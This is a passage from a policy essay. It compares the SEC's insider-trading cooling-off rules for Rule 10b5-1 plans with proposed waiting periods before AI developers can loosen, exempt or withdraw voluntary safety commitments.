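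Alan Jagolinzer found that bad news came an average of 72.2 days after insiders adopted their plans. This gives some support for a 90-day wait, but the average doesn't show how much of the news came after day 90. If half of it came on day 20 and half around day 124, the average would be about the same, and half of the news would come after the wait had ended. Jagolinzer also found that insiders were still earning abnormal returns after their fifth planned trade, over a period of 350 days, which suggests that some were using information that would stay useful for longer than any practical waiting period.

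All four studies used data from before the SEC required a wait, so they measure how long information lasted when insiders could use it immediately. An insider who has to wait 90 days has a reason to ignore secrets that will be public in a month and to use ones that take longer to come out, such as a gradual decline in orders. A wait based on the old data may therefore be too short to prevent the insider trading that continues under the rule.

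The SEC conceded that the studies "do not provide a precise estimate" of the right length. Ninety days seems defensible as a minimum, since it is longer than both the 60 days Larcker's team found for plans in general and Jagolinzer's average. But it is only at the bottom of Mavruk and Seyhun's range and is too short for the single-trade plans in Larcker's data. The SEC compromised between catching more of these trades and keeping executives willing to use plans.

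### Why the SEC gave up a flat 120 days

In January 2022 the SEC proposed that directors and officers wait at least 120 days in every case. A quarter lasts about 90 days, and companies on average disclose their results within 30 days of its end. A 120-day wait would therefore usually delay trading until after the company disclosed results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan, even if she adopted it on the first day. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had also recommended four months.

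The agency received more than 160 comment letters on its proposals, and many companies and law firms thought 120 days was too long. They argued that executives would stop using plans and instead sell during the limited periods when their companies let insiders trade. Sales that a plan would have spread over the year would then bunch together, which could make share prices more volatile. Many asked for 30 days, which several said was already common practice. The American Bar Association's securities committee suggested 60 days, or one business day after the quarter's earnings release if that came earlier. Senator Elizabeth Warren and three colleagues wanted the SEC to consider 180 days.

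The SEC agreed that 120 days would sometimes be longer than necessary, but it rejected proposals to end the wait at the *earlier* of a fixed date and the results. It chose the later date, so every executive waits at least 90 days, and kept the original 120 days as the maximum. In the table above, the new formula saves no time for the executive who adopts a plan in January, 20 days for the one who adopts in February, and 30 for the one who adopts in March. Across all adoption dates in that quarter, the wait averages about 99 days, and slightly more than half of the dates give the minimum of 90.

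The SEC didn't expect this to put many executives off using these plans. The defence can affect whether they are sued and how the lawsuit ends, and many companies ban insiders from trading for large parts of the year except under a plan.

The SEC also refused to make an exception for financial hardship. The law firm Wilson Sonsini had asked it to waive the waiting period for executives who faced an unexpected liability unrelated to trading. Judging such a claim would require examining the executive's assets, debts and other obligations. The SEC thought this case-by-case inquiry would undermine the predictability that the defence is supposed to provide, since an executive could not be sure she had the defence until someone had ruled on her finances. It also denied special treatment to venture capital funds whose partners sit on company boards, because it wasn't convinced that their circumstances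 were unique.

AI developers would probably ask for a hardship exception too, and OpenAI's clause about rivals is already a kind of one. The SEC's objection is stronger here, because deciding whether the exception applied would require judging a rival's safeguards as well as the developer's own position. But refusing an exception would also do more harm. An executive with a sudden tax bill may be able to borrow, or to sell outside her plan if she has no inside information. A developer that discovers its old commitment is making a model less safe would have no such alternative, unless the rule let it add other safeguards immediately.

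### If companies report only twice a year

The part of the wait linked to reports depends on how often companies must file them. The SEC asked for half-yearly reports for 15 years before it began requiring quarterly ones in 1970. On 5 May 2026 it proposed letting companies choose half-yearly reports again. Under the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a company that did so would file one report on its first six months, due 40 or 45 days after they end, and one annual report. The proposal was still pending on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton (2026), a business school publication, criticised it in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

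The SEC lists Rule 10b5-1 among the rules that would need technical amendments to fit semiannual reporting. The law firm Cooley (2026) points out in *The SEC’s Semiannual Reporting Proposal* that plans adopted in the first or third quarter would be more likely to face the full 120-day waiting period at companies that report twice a year.

In the worked example, the half-year report would be due on 9 August 2027, but the 120-day cap would end the chief executive's wait on 1 June, 69 days earlier. Although she would wait 20 days longer than under quarterly reporting, outsiders would be less protected, because the company might not yet have published anything about the quarter in which she signed.

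The problem is worse for a plan adopted at the end of March, when an executive may have a good idea of how the whole first quarter went. Her wait would end by 29 July, 11 days before the report was due. A plan adopted on 1 May would be less of a problem because its wait would last until 11 August, two business days after the report. The protection would therefore depend on the quarter in which she adopted her plan.

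Many companies may avoid this by continuing to announce quarterly earnings voluntarily while filing formal reports only twice a year, as Jenna Cooper of the law firm Latham & Watkins predicted in Bloomberg Government's *Insider Trading Anxiety Muddles SEC’s Semiannual Reporting Push* (2026). The article also reported that the SEC expected only 20% of companies to switch to semiannual reporting, partly because of worries about insider trading, although the agency wrote in its economic analysis that it could not quantify the number.

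Voluntary announcements would disclose much of the inside information, but the company would have more control over their contents. Another lawyer in the article, Matthew Franker of Covington & Burling, raised the case of a company that stops announcing quarterly results but still compiles them internally. Its executives would then hold material undisclosed figures for months. The SEC could address this by raising or removing the 120-day cap for companies that report half-yearly, and it asked for comments on how half-yearly reporting would affect trading plans.

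### What an AI developer has to publish, and when

A waiting period prevents people from benefiting from secret information only if the information becomes public or outdated before the wait ends. The SEC could largely rely on this happening with earnings information because companies already had to publish their results by a deadline, whether or not their executives wanted to trade. AI developers have no equivalent deadline for disclosing what they know about their unreleased models.

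The closest public equivalent to a quarterly report in California law is the transparency report that a developer must publish when it deploys a new frontier model. The developer chooses the launch date, so it also chooses the date of the report. California also requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. These summaries are more like a quarterly report, but they go to the state's emergency services office, not to the public.

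Anthropic has promised more than this in its own policy, including regular public risk reports. But it wrote the rules for those reports and can revise them, as it did in July 2026.

A developer with publicly traded shares also has to file reports on the SEC's schedule. These can reveal something about its models, as Anthropic's draft prospectuses did. But companies write them for investors, who may care more about delays and costs than about a model's score on a weapons test. A developer would not necessarily have to include such a result. If the SEC adopts its proposal, the developer could choose to report only twice a year.

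Inside knowledge about a model can stay private for much more or much less than 90 days. GPT-4 was released seven months after it was trained, while the system card for Claude Mythos Preview came out 42 days after the model's first internal use. For the eight revisions compared with launch dates above, the next launch came 22 days later on average and at most 57 days later, so a 90-day wait starting on the day of each revision would have ended after the launch every time.

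This comparison overstates the benefit of the waiting period, however, because it assumes that the launch dates would have stayed the same. The wait would bring out what the developer knows about its model only when the developer did not need to loosen its commitment. Suppose a developer loosens a commitment on 1 March and plans to launch a model on 1 April. If the model satisfies the old commitment, the developer can launch on time and publish its test results, and outsiders have two months to judge the looser text in light of them. If the model needs the looser text, the developer must postpone the launch until the end of May, and it can postpone the test results too. Outsiders would then know no more about the model at the end of the wait than at the start.

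An executive can't cause this problem by waiting, because her company has to report its earnings whether or not she sells her shares. If a developer uses a model only internally, there may never be a launch that makes the information public. Anthropic's pause on general releases shows that even a developer with finished models may delay publication for some time.

Inside knowledge about a model can also lose value without being published, because a result matters less once rivals have released something stronger. At the pace of launches in early 2026, this could happen within 90 days. But the developer would still be allowed to release a model that its old commitment would have blocked, even if it lost some customers to rivals during the wait. A fixed wait might therefore deter developers because delay is expensive, but it would not make them reveal anything.

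To reproduce what the SEC's rule does for earnings, the wait would have to last until the developer had published the test results that the old commitment made relevant. A 120-day cap would then be a mistake unless the law also set a deadline for publication, because a developer could withhold the results until the 120 days ran out and then launch under the looser text. The cap does little harm with quarterly reporting because companies can't delay their reports in this way, but it would quickly become a problem if reports came later, as they would under the half-yearly proposal.

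Outsiders would also need more than two business days to read and check what the developer published. Quarterly reports follow a standard form, and professional analysts are waiting for them. Safety reports vary more, and checking a claim about a dangerous ability may require new experiments. Greenblatt took nine days to object publicly to Anthropic's insider edit, which changed a single footnote.

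## Which changes count as a new plan

A waiting period would achieve little if an executive could wait once and then rewrite her plan freely. Suppose her wait is over and her plan tells a broker to sell 10,000 shares at $45. She then learns in confidence that a rival will offer $60 a share for the company. If she could raise her price to $59 and keep the plan's protection, she would gain $140,000 from this inside information, and outsiders would see only a plan that was months old.

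The SEC said it restarts the wait when a plan changes because of cases like this, where an insider raises the sale price on good news. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked it not to restart the wait. Under the final rule, anyone who changes the amount, price or timing of the planned trades ends the old plan and adopts a new one. The SEC said this includes changing a formula, algorithm or computer program in a way that affects any of the three.

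The SEC was codifying a principle from guidance it had issued in 2000. But until 2023 an executive could trade under a new plan on the day she adopted it, so treating a change as a new plan did little to restrict her.

Changes that don't alter the amount, price or timing of trades don't restart the cooling-off period. The SEC's examples are adjusting for a stock split and updating account information. If a company splits each share in two, an order to sell 1,000 shares at $40 becomes an order to sell 2,000 at $20, which is equivalent. An insider can also replace her broker, provided the new one gets the same instructions.

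The SEC (2017) also publishes staff answers to questions about the rule, last updated in August 2025. In one example, someone with a standing order to sell 10,000 shares raises it to 15,000. All sales under the larger order then belong to a new plan. Selling the extra shares separately would not affect the original plan, but the plan would not protect that sale.

Cancelling some of the planned trades also counts as a change. SEC staff used to say so in a separate answer, but they withdrew it in April 2025 because the rule's text now addresses the point more directly, according to *SEC Staff Updates Rule 10b5-1 Interpretive Guidance* (Mueller, Kwak and Korvin, 2025).

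### A plan changed in April

The chief executive in the earlier example adopted her plan on 1 February 2027 and could start trading on 13 May. If she raises her minimum price on 20 April, the February plan ends before any trades and a new cooling-off period begins.

Ninety days from 20 April is 19 July. She made the change in the quarter ending 30 June, and the company files its report for that quarter on the deadline, Monday 9 August. Two business days later is 11 August, and the 120-day cap falls on 18 August. So her wait ends on 11 August, after 113 days, and she can first trade on Thursday 12 August. Ashley, Breheny and colleagues (2023) explain in *SEC Staff Issues Guidance on Recent Rule 10b5-1 Amendments* that the filing day doesn't count even if the company files before the market opens.

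Changing one number has delayed her first trade by 91 days. The delay would be the same if she had lowered the price.

She must also certify again that she has no material nonpublic information, and she may be unable to do so on 20 April. The January to March quarter ended three weeks earlier and the company won't file its report until 10 May, so she has probably seen unpublished figures. According to SEC staff, somebody who adopts a plan while aware of inside information has no defence, even if the trades start only after the information is public.

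### Several plans at once

An executive could avoid changing her plan by writing the alternatives in advance. Suppose the shares trade at $40 and she signs three plans on the same day, each to sell 10,000 shares, at $42, $46 and $50. She has no inside information and waits as long as the rule requires. Months later she learns that the company is about to report excellent results, and she cancels the $42 and $46 plans before the news comes out. The remaining plan sells at $50, which earns her $80,000 more than the $42 plan would have.

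An insider with several plans can still trade under one that she never changed and that has completed its cooling-off period, so the SEC rejected the argument that a cooling-off period made a limit on multiple plans unnecessary. Since 2023, an insider generally loses the defence if she has more than one plan outstanding for open-market trades during the same period. The SEC first proposed a separate limit for each class of a company's securities. The North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state securities regulators, pointed out that insiders could then set up parallel plans for common shares, preferred shares and options, whose values tend to move together. The SEC then extended the limit to all of the company's securities.

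There are a few exceptions. A single plan can use several brokers, but changing the instructions to one of them counts as changing the whole plan. Insiders can also have a separate arrangement that sells just enough shares to cover the tax due when a share award vests, as long as they don't control the timing.

An executive may also arrange for a later plan to start when her current one ends. If she lets the current plan finish, trading under the later plan can begin immediately, provided the later plan's cooling-off period is over. If she cancels the current plan early, that cooling-off period runs from the cancellation date.

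The SEC illustrates this with an employee who waits only 30 days because she is not a director or officer. Her current plan's last possible trade is on 31 May 2023, and her next plan starts on 1 June. If she cancels the current plan on 15 May, she loses the defence for the next one, because it starts only 17 days later. It could have qualified if she had set it to start on 1 July. Without this condition, insiders could keep a spare plan ready and switch to it when they learned something useful.

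The SEC allows only one single-trade plan in twelve months because it doubted that a wait would be enough for such plans. Larcker's data suggested that even 120 days was too short. Two law firms objected that an insider could split the trade in two. The SEC replied that splitting a trade over several days would probably reduce the profit, because insiders have to report their trades publicly and the later sales would come after the report. It also defined single-trade plans by their practical effect. A plan doesn't count as one if it leaves the broker free to split the sale, or if it sells set amounts at each of several possible future prices.

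### The terms of a safety framework

Amount, price and timing cover nearly everything that matters about a share sale, but a safety framework is a long prose document that three numbers can't summarize. California requires developers to justify material modifications, but "material" is vague, and the developer is the first to interpret it. For example, when Anthropic published version 3.1 of its policy, in its public log it described some of the changes only as "smaller edits for style and clarity".

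A list of terms would leave less room for this. It has to be short enough to apply without much argument, and complete enough that a developer can't loosen a commitment without touching something on it. Four terms seem like a reasonable start:

- the ability threshold, meaning what a model must be able to do before the commitment applies
- the required safeguard, meaning what the developer must then do
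- the scope, meaning which models and uses the commitment covers, including use inside the company
- the date or frequency of testing

As with formulas in trading plans, changing a definition or a test method would count if it affected any of these terms.

Anthropic's May 2025 footnote clearly counts as a new plan because it reduced the set of attackers that the company's security had to withstand, which changed the required safeguard. The edit was short and the company called it minor, but neither fact affects whether it counts.

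Edits that redefine a word are harder to classify, because a developer can say it only cleared up an ambiguity. One workable test is whether the edit rules out a stricter reading that a reasonable reader could have held the developer to. Correcting a spelling mistake would not count as a new plan under this test. Anthropic's April 2026 edit to its research threshold would, because anyone who had read the threshold as being about researchers' productivity would have expected a model to cross it sooner.

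A developer can also loosen a commitment without editing it. For example, a policy might require stronger security once a model can do the work of a junior researcher. For two years, the developer might count a model as qualifying if it can finish most of a set of week-long tasks, then decide that a junior researcher must also choose her own research questions. The threshold would be higher, but comparing the policy's text before and after would not reveal the change. Trading plans are less exposed to this because a price needs little interpretation. If the plan sets a price of $45 and the executive has the broker wait for $50, the sale departs from the plan and she loses the defence.

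A developer could be required to publish its interpretation of a commitment each time it applied it, so that a later change of interpretation would count as a change to the commitment's terms. SEC staff do something similar with their own interpretations. Mueller and colleagues report that in the 2025 update the staff revised 18 answers, withdrew three and added two, and published comparisons with the earlier wording. But this requirement would not help the first time a developer applied a commitment, because it could still choose its interpretation after seeing the test results.

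Sometimes a developer raises a threshold and strengthens the safeguard in the same revision. Suppose it scores models from 0 to 10 on some dangerous ability. The old policy requires moderate security from a score of 5, while the new one requires much stronger security from a score of 7. Outsiders might think this exchange fair even if the developer knows that its next model scores 6 and will no longer need the security. Weighing the two changes against each other requires knowing which models are coming, which outsiders don't. The list avoids this problem because either change alone starts the wait.

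The list doesn't cover a developer turning a commitment into a goal. The developer could keep the same threshold, safeguard, scope and testing dates but replace "we will" with "we aim to". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did something like this when it moved most of the stricter measures into recommendations for the industry. So the list needs a fifth term, the force of the commitment, which includes any exceptions and who can waive it. OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals would then also count as a new plan.

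*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A waiting rule would still allow such honesty, because a developer could announce immediately that it no longer expected to keep a promise, though it couldn't act on the announcement until the wait was over.

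Developers can also move commitments into other documents, which may be easier to change. The SEC's approach to a plan with several brokers suggests treating the framework and any document it relies on as one plan. Moving a commitment word for word would then be an administrative change, but weakening it after the move would start a cooling-off period.

Even with five terms, developers could avoid the rule by writing a framework that names no threshold, since there would be none to change. A rule that penalises changes therefore encourages vagueness. Trading plans can leave terms open too, but only if the insider gives up the choice. SEC staff accept a plan under which a broker sells 5,000 shares a month on dates the broker chooses, as long as the insider can't influence the dates and the broker has no inside information. A framework could similarly leave a threshold to the judgement of someone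 outside the company. Unlike the broker, that person would have inside information, because they would have to see the test results. The protection would come from their having no stake in the launch.

### Telling loosening from tightening

A rule that delayed only loosening would need somebody to decide which changes loosen a commitment. The developer knows the most about a change but gains from calling it neutral. A regulator would have to judge technical questions about models it may not have seen. Even classifying past changes is laborious, as Zhu's study shows.

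The securities rule applies whichever way a change goes. An executive who lowers her price, or decides to sell fewer shares, waits as long as one who raises her price. If AI developers faced the same rule, an enforcer would only have to establish that one of the five terms had changed. That is much easier than establishing which way it changed, and it doesn't depend on what the developer knows about its next model.

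The main objection is that the rule would also delay improvements. Delaying a new safeguard could harm other people, whereas delaying an executive's harmless change to her trading plan mostly hurts her.

Restarting the wait for the whole document would make this worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, dates the next three versions to 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. The versions came 27 to 43 days apart. If each revision had restarted a 90-day wait for everything still pending, the changes in version 3.0 would have taken effect on 6 October instead of 25 May. The April revision that strengthened outside review would have contributed to that delay. A company under such a rule would have a reason to save up its improvements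 or not make them.

It would be better to give each commitment its own cooling-off period. A trading plan is short and its terms work together, so it makes sense to restart the period for the whole plan, but a change to the schedule for testing biological risks has little to do with a change to security against theft. The drawback is that outsiders would have to track several pending changes at once, so the developer would need to publish an up-to-date list of the commitments in force.

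Requiring the developer to follow both the old and the new text during the wait could avoid most of the delay to improvements. A developer that has promised to test every six months can start testing every three months without breaking its old promise. Tightening would therefore take effect at once and loosening only after the wait, and nobody would have to classify a change as one or the other. In the example with scores, a model at 6 would still need the old security, and a model at 8 would already need the stronger kind. Executives have no equivalent option, because they cannot sell the same shares at both $45 and $59.

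Following both texts will sometimes be wasteful. For Anthropic's longer testing interval of 2024, a 90-day wait would have meant roughly one more round of tests on the old schedule, which seems acceptable. For a few changes, following both texts would be impossible. Anthropic could not have narrowed staff access to unredacted risk reports, as it did in July 2026, while still giving everyone the old access. When the texts conflict, the old one should apply by default, since otherwise a developer could escape the wait by drafting a conflict. But somebody outside the company should be able to make an exception if following the old text would be dangerous.

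### Loosenings held in reserve

A developer could still get around these rules by preparing its loosenings early. Suppose that in January it announces three amendments, one permitting weaker security, one letting it skip a type of test, and one exempting models that only its staff use. From April, it can activate any of them if it considers this necessary, but the strict policy stays in force until it does. In June the developer learns that its next model would trigger the security requirement, so it activates the first amendment and launches the model. It announced the amendment more than 90 days earlier, but decided to use it only after learning that the requirement would apply.

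This is the same trick as signing three trading plans at different prices and later cancelling two of them. In both cases the insider completes the waiting period before learning anything and makes the important choice afterwards.

Some existing exceptions, such as OpenAI's clause about rivals, already work partly in this way. A trading plan can also include a condition without this being a problem, such as an order to sell if the share price reaches $50, but the market decides whether the price gets there. OpenAI's exception would be comparable if an outside body had to confirm what the rival had done. Because OpenAI confirms this itself, it has more control over the trigger than the executive has over the share price.

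The equivalent of the SEC's limit would be to allow one pending loosening per commitment, taking effect on a date fixed in the announcement rather than when the developer chose. A developer that withdrew a loosening would have to announce it again and repeat the wait before using it. It could schedule a replacement for a commitment that was due to expire, but if it ended the commitment early, the wait for the replacement would start on the day the commitment ended.

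Developers could still loosen everything long before any launch, but the looser text would then be their actual policy, and customers and regulators could judge them by it. The limit prevents a developer from getting credit for a strict policy while keeping a looser one ready.

An exemption for one named model is a safety framework's closest equivalent to a single-trade plan. It may deserve a similar limit, perhaps one exemption in twelve months, because a developer would be most tempted to ask for one when it knew the model would fail the ordinary test. At the pace of Anthropic's launches in early 2026, a yearly limit could matter soon. A developer might try to avoid the limit by wording the exemption generally when only one model would benefit. The SEC's practical-effect test would be the right response, but someone with access to the unreleased models would have to check how many the exemption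 covered.

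## Cancelling a plan and abandoning a commitment

Changing a trading plan's price restarts the cooling-off period, but an executive can cancel the plan without waiting, even if her reason is inside information. If the executive who hears of the secret $60 takeover offer cancels her plan to sell 10,000 shares at $45, she keeps her shares and receives $150,000 more from the takeover than she would have from the sale.

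She can do this because the 1934 statute bans deception "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security", and she has neither bought nor sold. SEC staff agree that ending a plan while holding material nonpublic information does not by itself make an insider liable, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Publishes Updated Interpretive Guidance On Rule 10b5-1 Trading Plans*.

Free cancellation also lets an executive profit from a plan she signed without inside information, even after the full cooling-off period. Suppose she adopts a plan in February to sell 10,000 shares on 1 September, and the price stays at $40 until then. In August she learns whether the company has won a large contract, which it will announce in October. The shares will rise to $50 if it has won and fall to $30 if it has lost. If it has lost, she lets the plan run and sells at $40. If it has won, she cancels and keeps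 shares that will soon be worth $50. With even odds she averages $45 a share, while an executive who couldn't cancel would get $40, a difference of $50,000 on 10,000 shares. The cooling-off period can't prevent this, because she learned the outcome after it had ended.

In *Cancellable Insider Trading Plans*, Lenkey (2019) models this choice mathematically. The insider's best plan in the model balances diversifying her wealth against exploiting the option to cancel. Plans generally make both insiders and outsiders better off, provided that insiders know sufficiently more than outsiders. Removing the option to cancel improves welfare further under many, but not all, of the conditions he considers.

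### What the SEC did about cancellation

In June 2021, Gensler said the SEC was considering limits on cancelling plans, according to *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025). The final rule contains no such limits, but it requires companies to disclose in their next quarterly or annual report that a director or officer has ended a plan. If an executive cancels on 1 July 2027, outsiders may not find out until 9 November, when the report for July to September is due.

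Kim and colleagues read this as a compromise between immediate disclosure and none. Several commenters had opposed immediate disclosure because a cancelled sale could alert investors to an event such as a coming merger, and the most sophisticated investors would be best placed to profit. The delay could grow if companies reported only twice a year and the SEC kept this disclosure in the regular reports. Outsiders might then not learn of a plan cancelled on 1 January until August.

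The executive must also act in good faith for as long as the plan lasts. SEC staff warn that if cancelling the plan casts doubt on her good faith, she can lose the defence for sales she has already made under it. The warning appears in *April 2025 10b5-1 C&DI Updates* (2025), a comparison of the staff's old and new guidance by the law firm Gibson Dunn. This is a real threat to someone who sells every month and cancels just before good news, because she has earlier sales to defend. It hardly affects the executive with one sale planned for September, because she has no sale to defend if she cancels and has done nothing that looks suspicious if she lets the plan run.

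Finally, if she wants the defence again, she must adopt a new plan and wait through another cooling-off period. This stops her from cancelling a sale at $40 and arranging a protected one at $50 a week later. But once the company has announced the contract, she can sell without a plan, as long as she knows no other secrets and the company's own policy lets her trade.

Those company policies may do more than the SEC's rule to restrain cancellations. *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026) points out that many companies require legal approval before an insider ends a plan. A company lawyer who knows about the contract could refuse, although the SEC doesn't require companies to give anyone that power.

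### What happened after insiders cancelled

Early evidence that insiders use this gap came from cancellations that companies chose to announce. Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that insiders tended to end sales plans early when performance was about to improve, which made them less likely to sell at low prices. However, investors may have read the announcements as good news and bid up the shares. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) studied chief executives' share sales and also concluded that some executives appear to benefit from inside information by cancelling plans selectively.

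Kim and colleagues had better data because companies now have to disclose cancellations. They searched company reports from June 2023 to June 2025 and found 687 mentions of ended plans. They dropped cases in which the insider had left the company, the plan had reached its normal end, or a new plan had followed. That left 311 sales plans that insiders had chosen to cancel. On average, the insider cancelled 213 days after adopting the plan, with 246 days still to run, and the company disclosed the cancellation 82 days later.

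The shares did unusually well afterwards.

| Days after cancellation | Plans measured | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 311 | 1.5% (not statistically significant) |
| 60 | 302 | 4.5% |
| 90 | 284 | 6.8% |
| 180 | 245 | 10.7% |

For comparison, abnormal returns over the 180 days after all insider sales in the 2021–2024 data averaged −0.6%. The median sale under a trading plan in that data was about $335,000, and a 10.7% gain on it is about $36,000.

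Investors' reactions to the cancellations can't explain much of the 4.5% gain in the first 60 days. Kim and colleagues found only two cancellations that companies had announced promptly, and about three quarters became public more than 60 days after the event, so most of the gain came before outsiders could have known.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The reported test statistic implies a 95% range of roughly 2% to 19% for the 180-day figure. Kim and colleagues also measured returns against an index that weights all companies equally. Large technology companies did very well in this period, so if the cancelling insiders worked mainly at such companies, some of the apparent gain may just reflect the strong performance of that group.

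There are also innocent reasons to cancel. Share prices had already been rising before these cancellations, and an insider might keep her shares because she was optimistic, without having inside information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini told the SEC that some officers cancel sales at very favourable prices to avoid even the appearance of an unfair advantage. That could explain why cancellations follow price rises, but not why prices kept rising afterwards. The study is good evidence that insiders tend to cancel before their shares do well, but weaker evidence that they cancel because of inside information.

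These figures can't establish whether the 2022 rule reduced the practice, because there are no comprehensive records of earlier cancellations. Kim and colleagues note that cancellations are relatively rare and say the disclosure requirement may be one reason. They suggest that faster disclosure might deter more of the opportunistic ones. Their results on gifts of shares offer some support, since signs of backdating disappeared among large gifts once insiders had to report them within two business days. But faster disclosure would work differently from a cooling-off period. An executive who cancels a sale before good news still keeps her more valuable shares, so disclosure can deter her only by attracting scrutiny.

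### What remains when the commitment is gone

Even an executive who cancels for bad reasons gets only the gain on shares she already owns. She can't use the secret to buy more, or to sell. A developer that withdraws a safety commitment may be able to go ahead with the very thing it had promised not to do. The argument for treating the two differently has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trading plan is an exception to a ban. An executive who cancels her plan is back under the ban, and cannot trade while she knows a secret.
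2. A voluntary safety commitment is a limit on what a developer is otherwise free to do. A developer that withdraws the commitment gets that freedom back.
3. A waiting rule should delay the steps that leave insiders freer to act on what they know.
4. Therefore, a waiting rule for AI should delay withdrawals, even though the SEC lets executives cancel their plans immediately.

If lawmakers ignored this difference and copied the SEC's rule exactly, they would give developers a reason to abandon a safety commitment entirely rather than weaken it. Suppose a developer has promised strong security for its next model but wants to launch on 1 April without it. If it lowers the standard on 1 March, it has to wait until 30 May. If it deletes the standard instead, it can launch on 1 April, and it could later restore the old standard and take credit for doing so.

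Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 but dropped the promise 52 days before launching Claude Opus 4. A rule that treated withdrawals as the SEC treats cancelled plans would have allowed this. Under a 90-day wait for withdrawals, the promise would have stayed in force until 38 days after the launch date, so Anthropic would have had to define ASL-4 before launching or postpone the launch.

The first premise holds even though executives can profit from cancelling, because the premise only concerns what they may do afterwards. The third follows from the purpose of the cooling-off period. The second is the most open to challenge, since a developer that drops a commitment isn't always free to do as it likes.

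### Statutes, vaguer wording and expiry

The second premise fails when a statute imposes the same duty as the commitment. If the law requires a developer to protect its model weights against organised criminals, deleting a matching promise doesn't change what the developer must do, so delaying the deletion would be pointless. The developer is then in the same position as an executive who cancels her plan. But if the law covers only outside hackers and the developer's policy also covers employees, deleting the policy would free the developer from guarding against employees. The wait should therefore apply to the part of the policy that covers employees.

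A statute can also require a developer to publish a framework without specifying what it must contain. The developer then can't withdraw the whole document, but it can remove one commitment after another and still comply. Removing a commitment frees the developer from it as fully as if the statute did not exist, unless the law separately requires that particular safeguard.

Replacing a commitment with a vaguer one is closer to withdrawing it than to changing it. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model without strong security if it scores above 5 on a test of dangerous abilities. The developer replaces this with a promise of "security proportionate to the risk", and its next model scores 6. The old promise would have ruled out releasing that model without strong security, but the new one lets the developer decide how much security is enough. The policy still has a section on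 security, but the developer has in effect withdrawn its original commitment for this model.

An executive loses the Rule 10b5-1 defence if her trading plan is vague enough to leave her a choice about trades. One of the SEC staff's answers in Gibson Dunn's comparison describes someone who buys the right to sell 10,000 shares at a fixed price at any time in the next year. He has no defence if he knows inside information when he decides to use that right, even if he knew none when he bought it. A developer with a vague safety commitment keeps the same sort of choice, but can use it. An AI rule should therefore treat a vague replacement as a withdrawal to the extent that it permits what the old text forbade.

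The expiry of a commitment is harder to classify. Suppose a developer promises in January 2027 to let outside experts test every new model until the end of 2028. On 1 January 2029 it is no longer bound, consistent with the second premise. But outsiders will have known the end date for almost two years, and the developer chose it before knowing anything about the models it would be launching by then, so another 90 days would add little. The developer might postpone a launch until the promise expired, but customers and regulators could at least anticipate that.

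Short promises that a developer keeps renewing are more of a problem. If a promise lasts 60 days and the developer has renewed it ten times, outsiders will probably expect an eleventh renewal. The developer can look at its latest test results and let the promise lapse, which has the same effect as withdrawing it, even though the developer hasn't edited or deleted anything. A rule could prevent this by requiring 90 days' notice before any commitment ended and keeping the commitment in force during the notice period. An end date announced at the start would count as notice if it was at least 90 days away.

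### Attaching the wait to the launch

A defender of the SEC's approach could reply that the SEC doesn't delay changes to a plan's text either. An executive can rewrite her plan at any time and has to wait only before trading under it. A rule for AI developers could likewise let them loosen or drop a commitment at once, but bar them from launching any model it would have restricted for, say, 90 days. Developers then couldn't launch sooner by dropping a commitment than by loosening it, so the SEC's lenient treatment of cancellation would do no harm.

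This is a good reply, and probably the simplest way to write the rule, but it assumes that someone can forbid the launch. Launching a model after withdrawing a voluntary promise is not generally illegal, so a law or contract would have to impose the kind of ban that executives already face. A developer could adopt the waiting rule voluntarily, but it could then cancel that rule too. It would at least have to promise to observe the same waiting period before cancelling the rule, and outsiders would still be relying on its word.

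The reply also depends on the launch being the event worth delaying. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, and a thief could steal a model's weights before any launch. A rule that delayed only public release would address neither risk. A better rule would delay the first action that the old commitment would have forbidden, whether that was training a model, using it internally or releasing it.

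Moving the wait to the launch would still require comparing texts, because someone would have to read the old commitment to see what it forbade. A flat wait before every launch would avoid that. The developer would publish the commitments that applied to a model, then wait 90 days before releasing it, whether or not the commitments had changed. These waits could overlap, so the developer could still launch models more often than every 90 days. But the rule would also delay developers that had never loosened a commitment, and could hold back an update meant mainly to make a model safer.

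## Whether the 2022 amendments reduced trading on inside information

All of these versions of a waiting rule would delay some launches. The delay is worthwhile only if waiting reduces what developers gain from inside knowledge, which is the third premise of the argument. Nobody has tested this premise on AI developers, but since early 2023 executives have had to wait before trading under new or changed Rule 10b5-1 plans, and several research teams have compared executives' trades before and after the requirement took effect.

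### How soon insiders sell after adopting a plan

In the October 2025 version of their study, Kim and colleagues analysed 174,634 share sales by officers and directors between 2021 and 2024. They classed sales through the end of March 2023 as before the amendments and later sales as after. They left out 2020 because of the pandemic and the weaker enforcement of insider trading law under the previous administration. A sale counted as a plan sale if the insider said so in a footnote to the trade report or, from March 2023, ticked the new box.

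Before the amendments, 31.1% of plan sales with a known adoption date came within 90 days of adoption, compared with 1.7% afterwards. Under the SEC's full formula, which includes the wait for the financial report, the share of early sales fell from 32.8% to 2.2%. The quarterly figure stayed around 30% until the amendments took effect, then suddenly fell almost to zero.

Some of the remaining early sales came from plans adopted before 27 February 2023, which the SEC exempted from the cooling-off period. Several hundred came from newer plans, so the rule did not protect the sellers. Share prices did not fall significantly after these non-compliant sales, so there is little sign that the sellers were taking a legal risk to trade on inside information.

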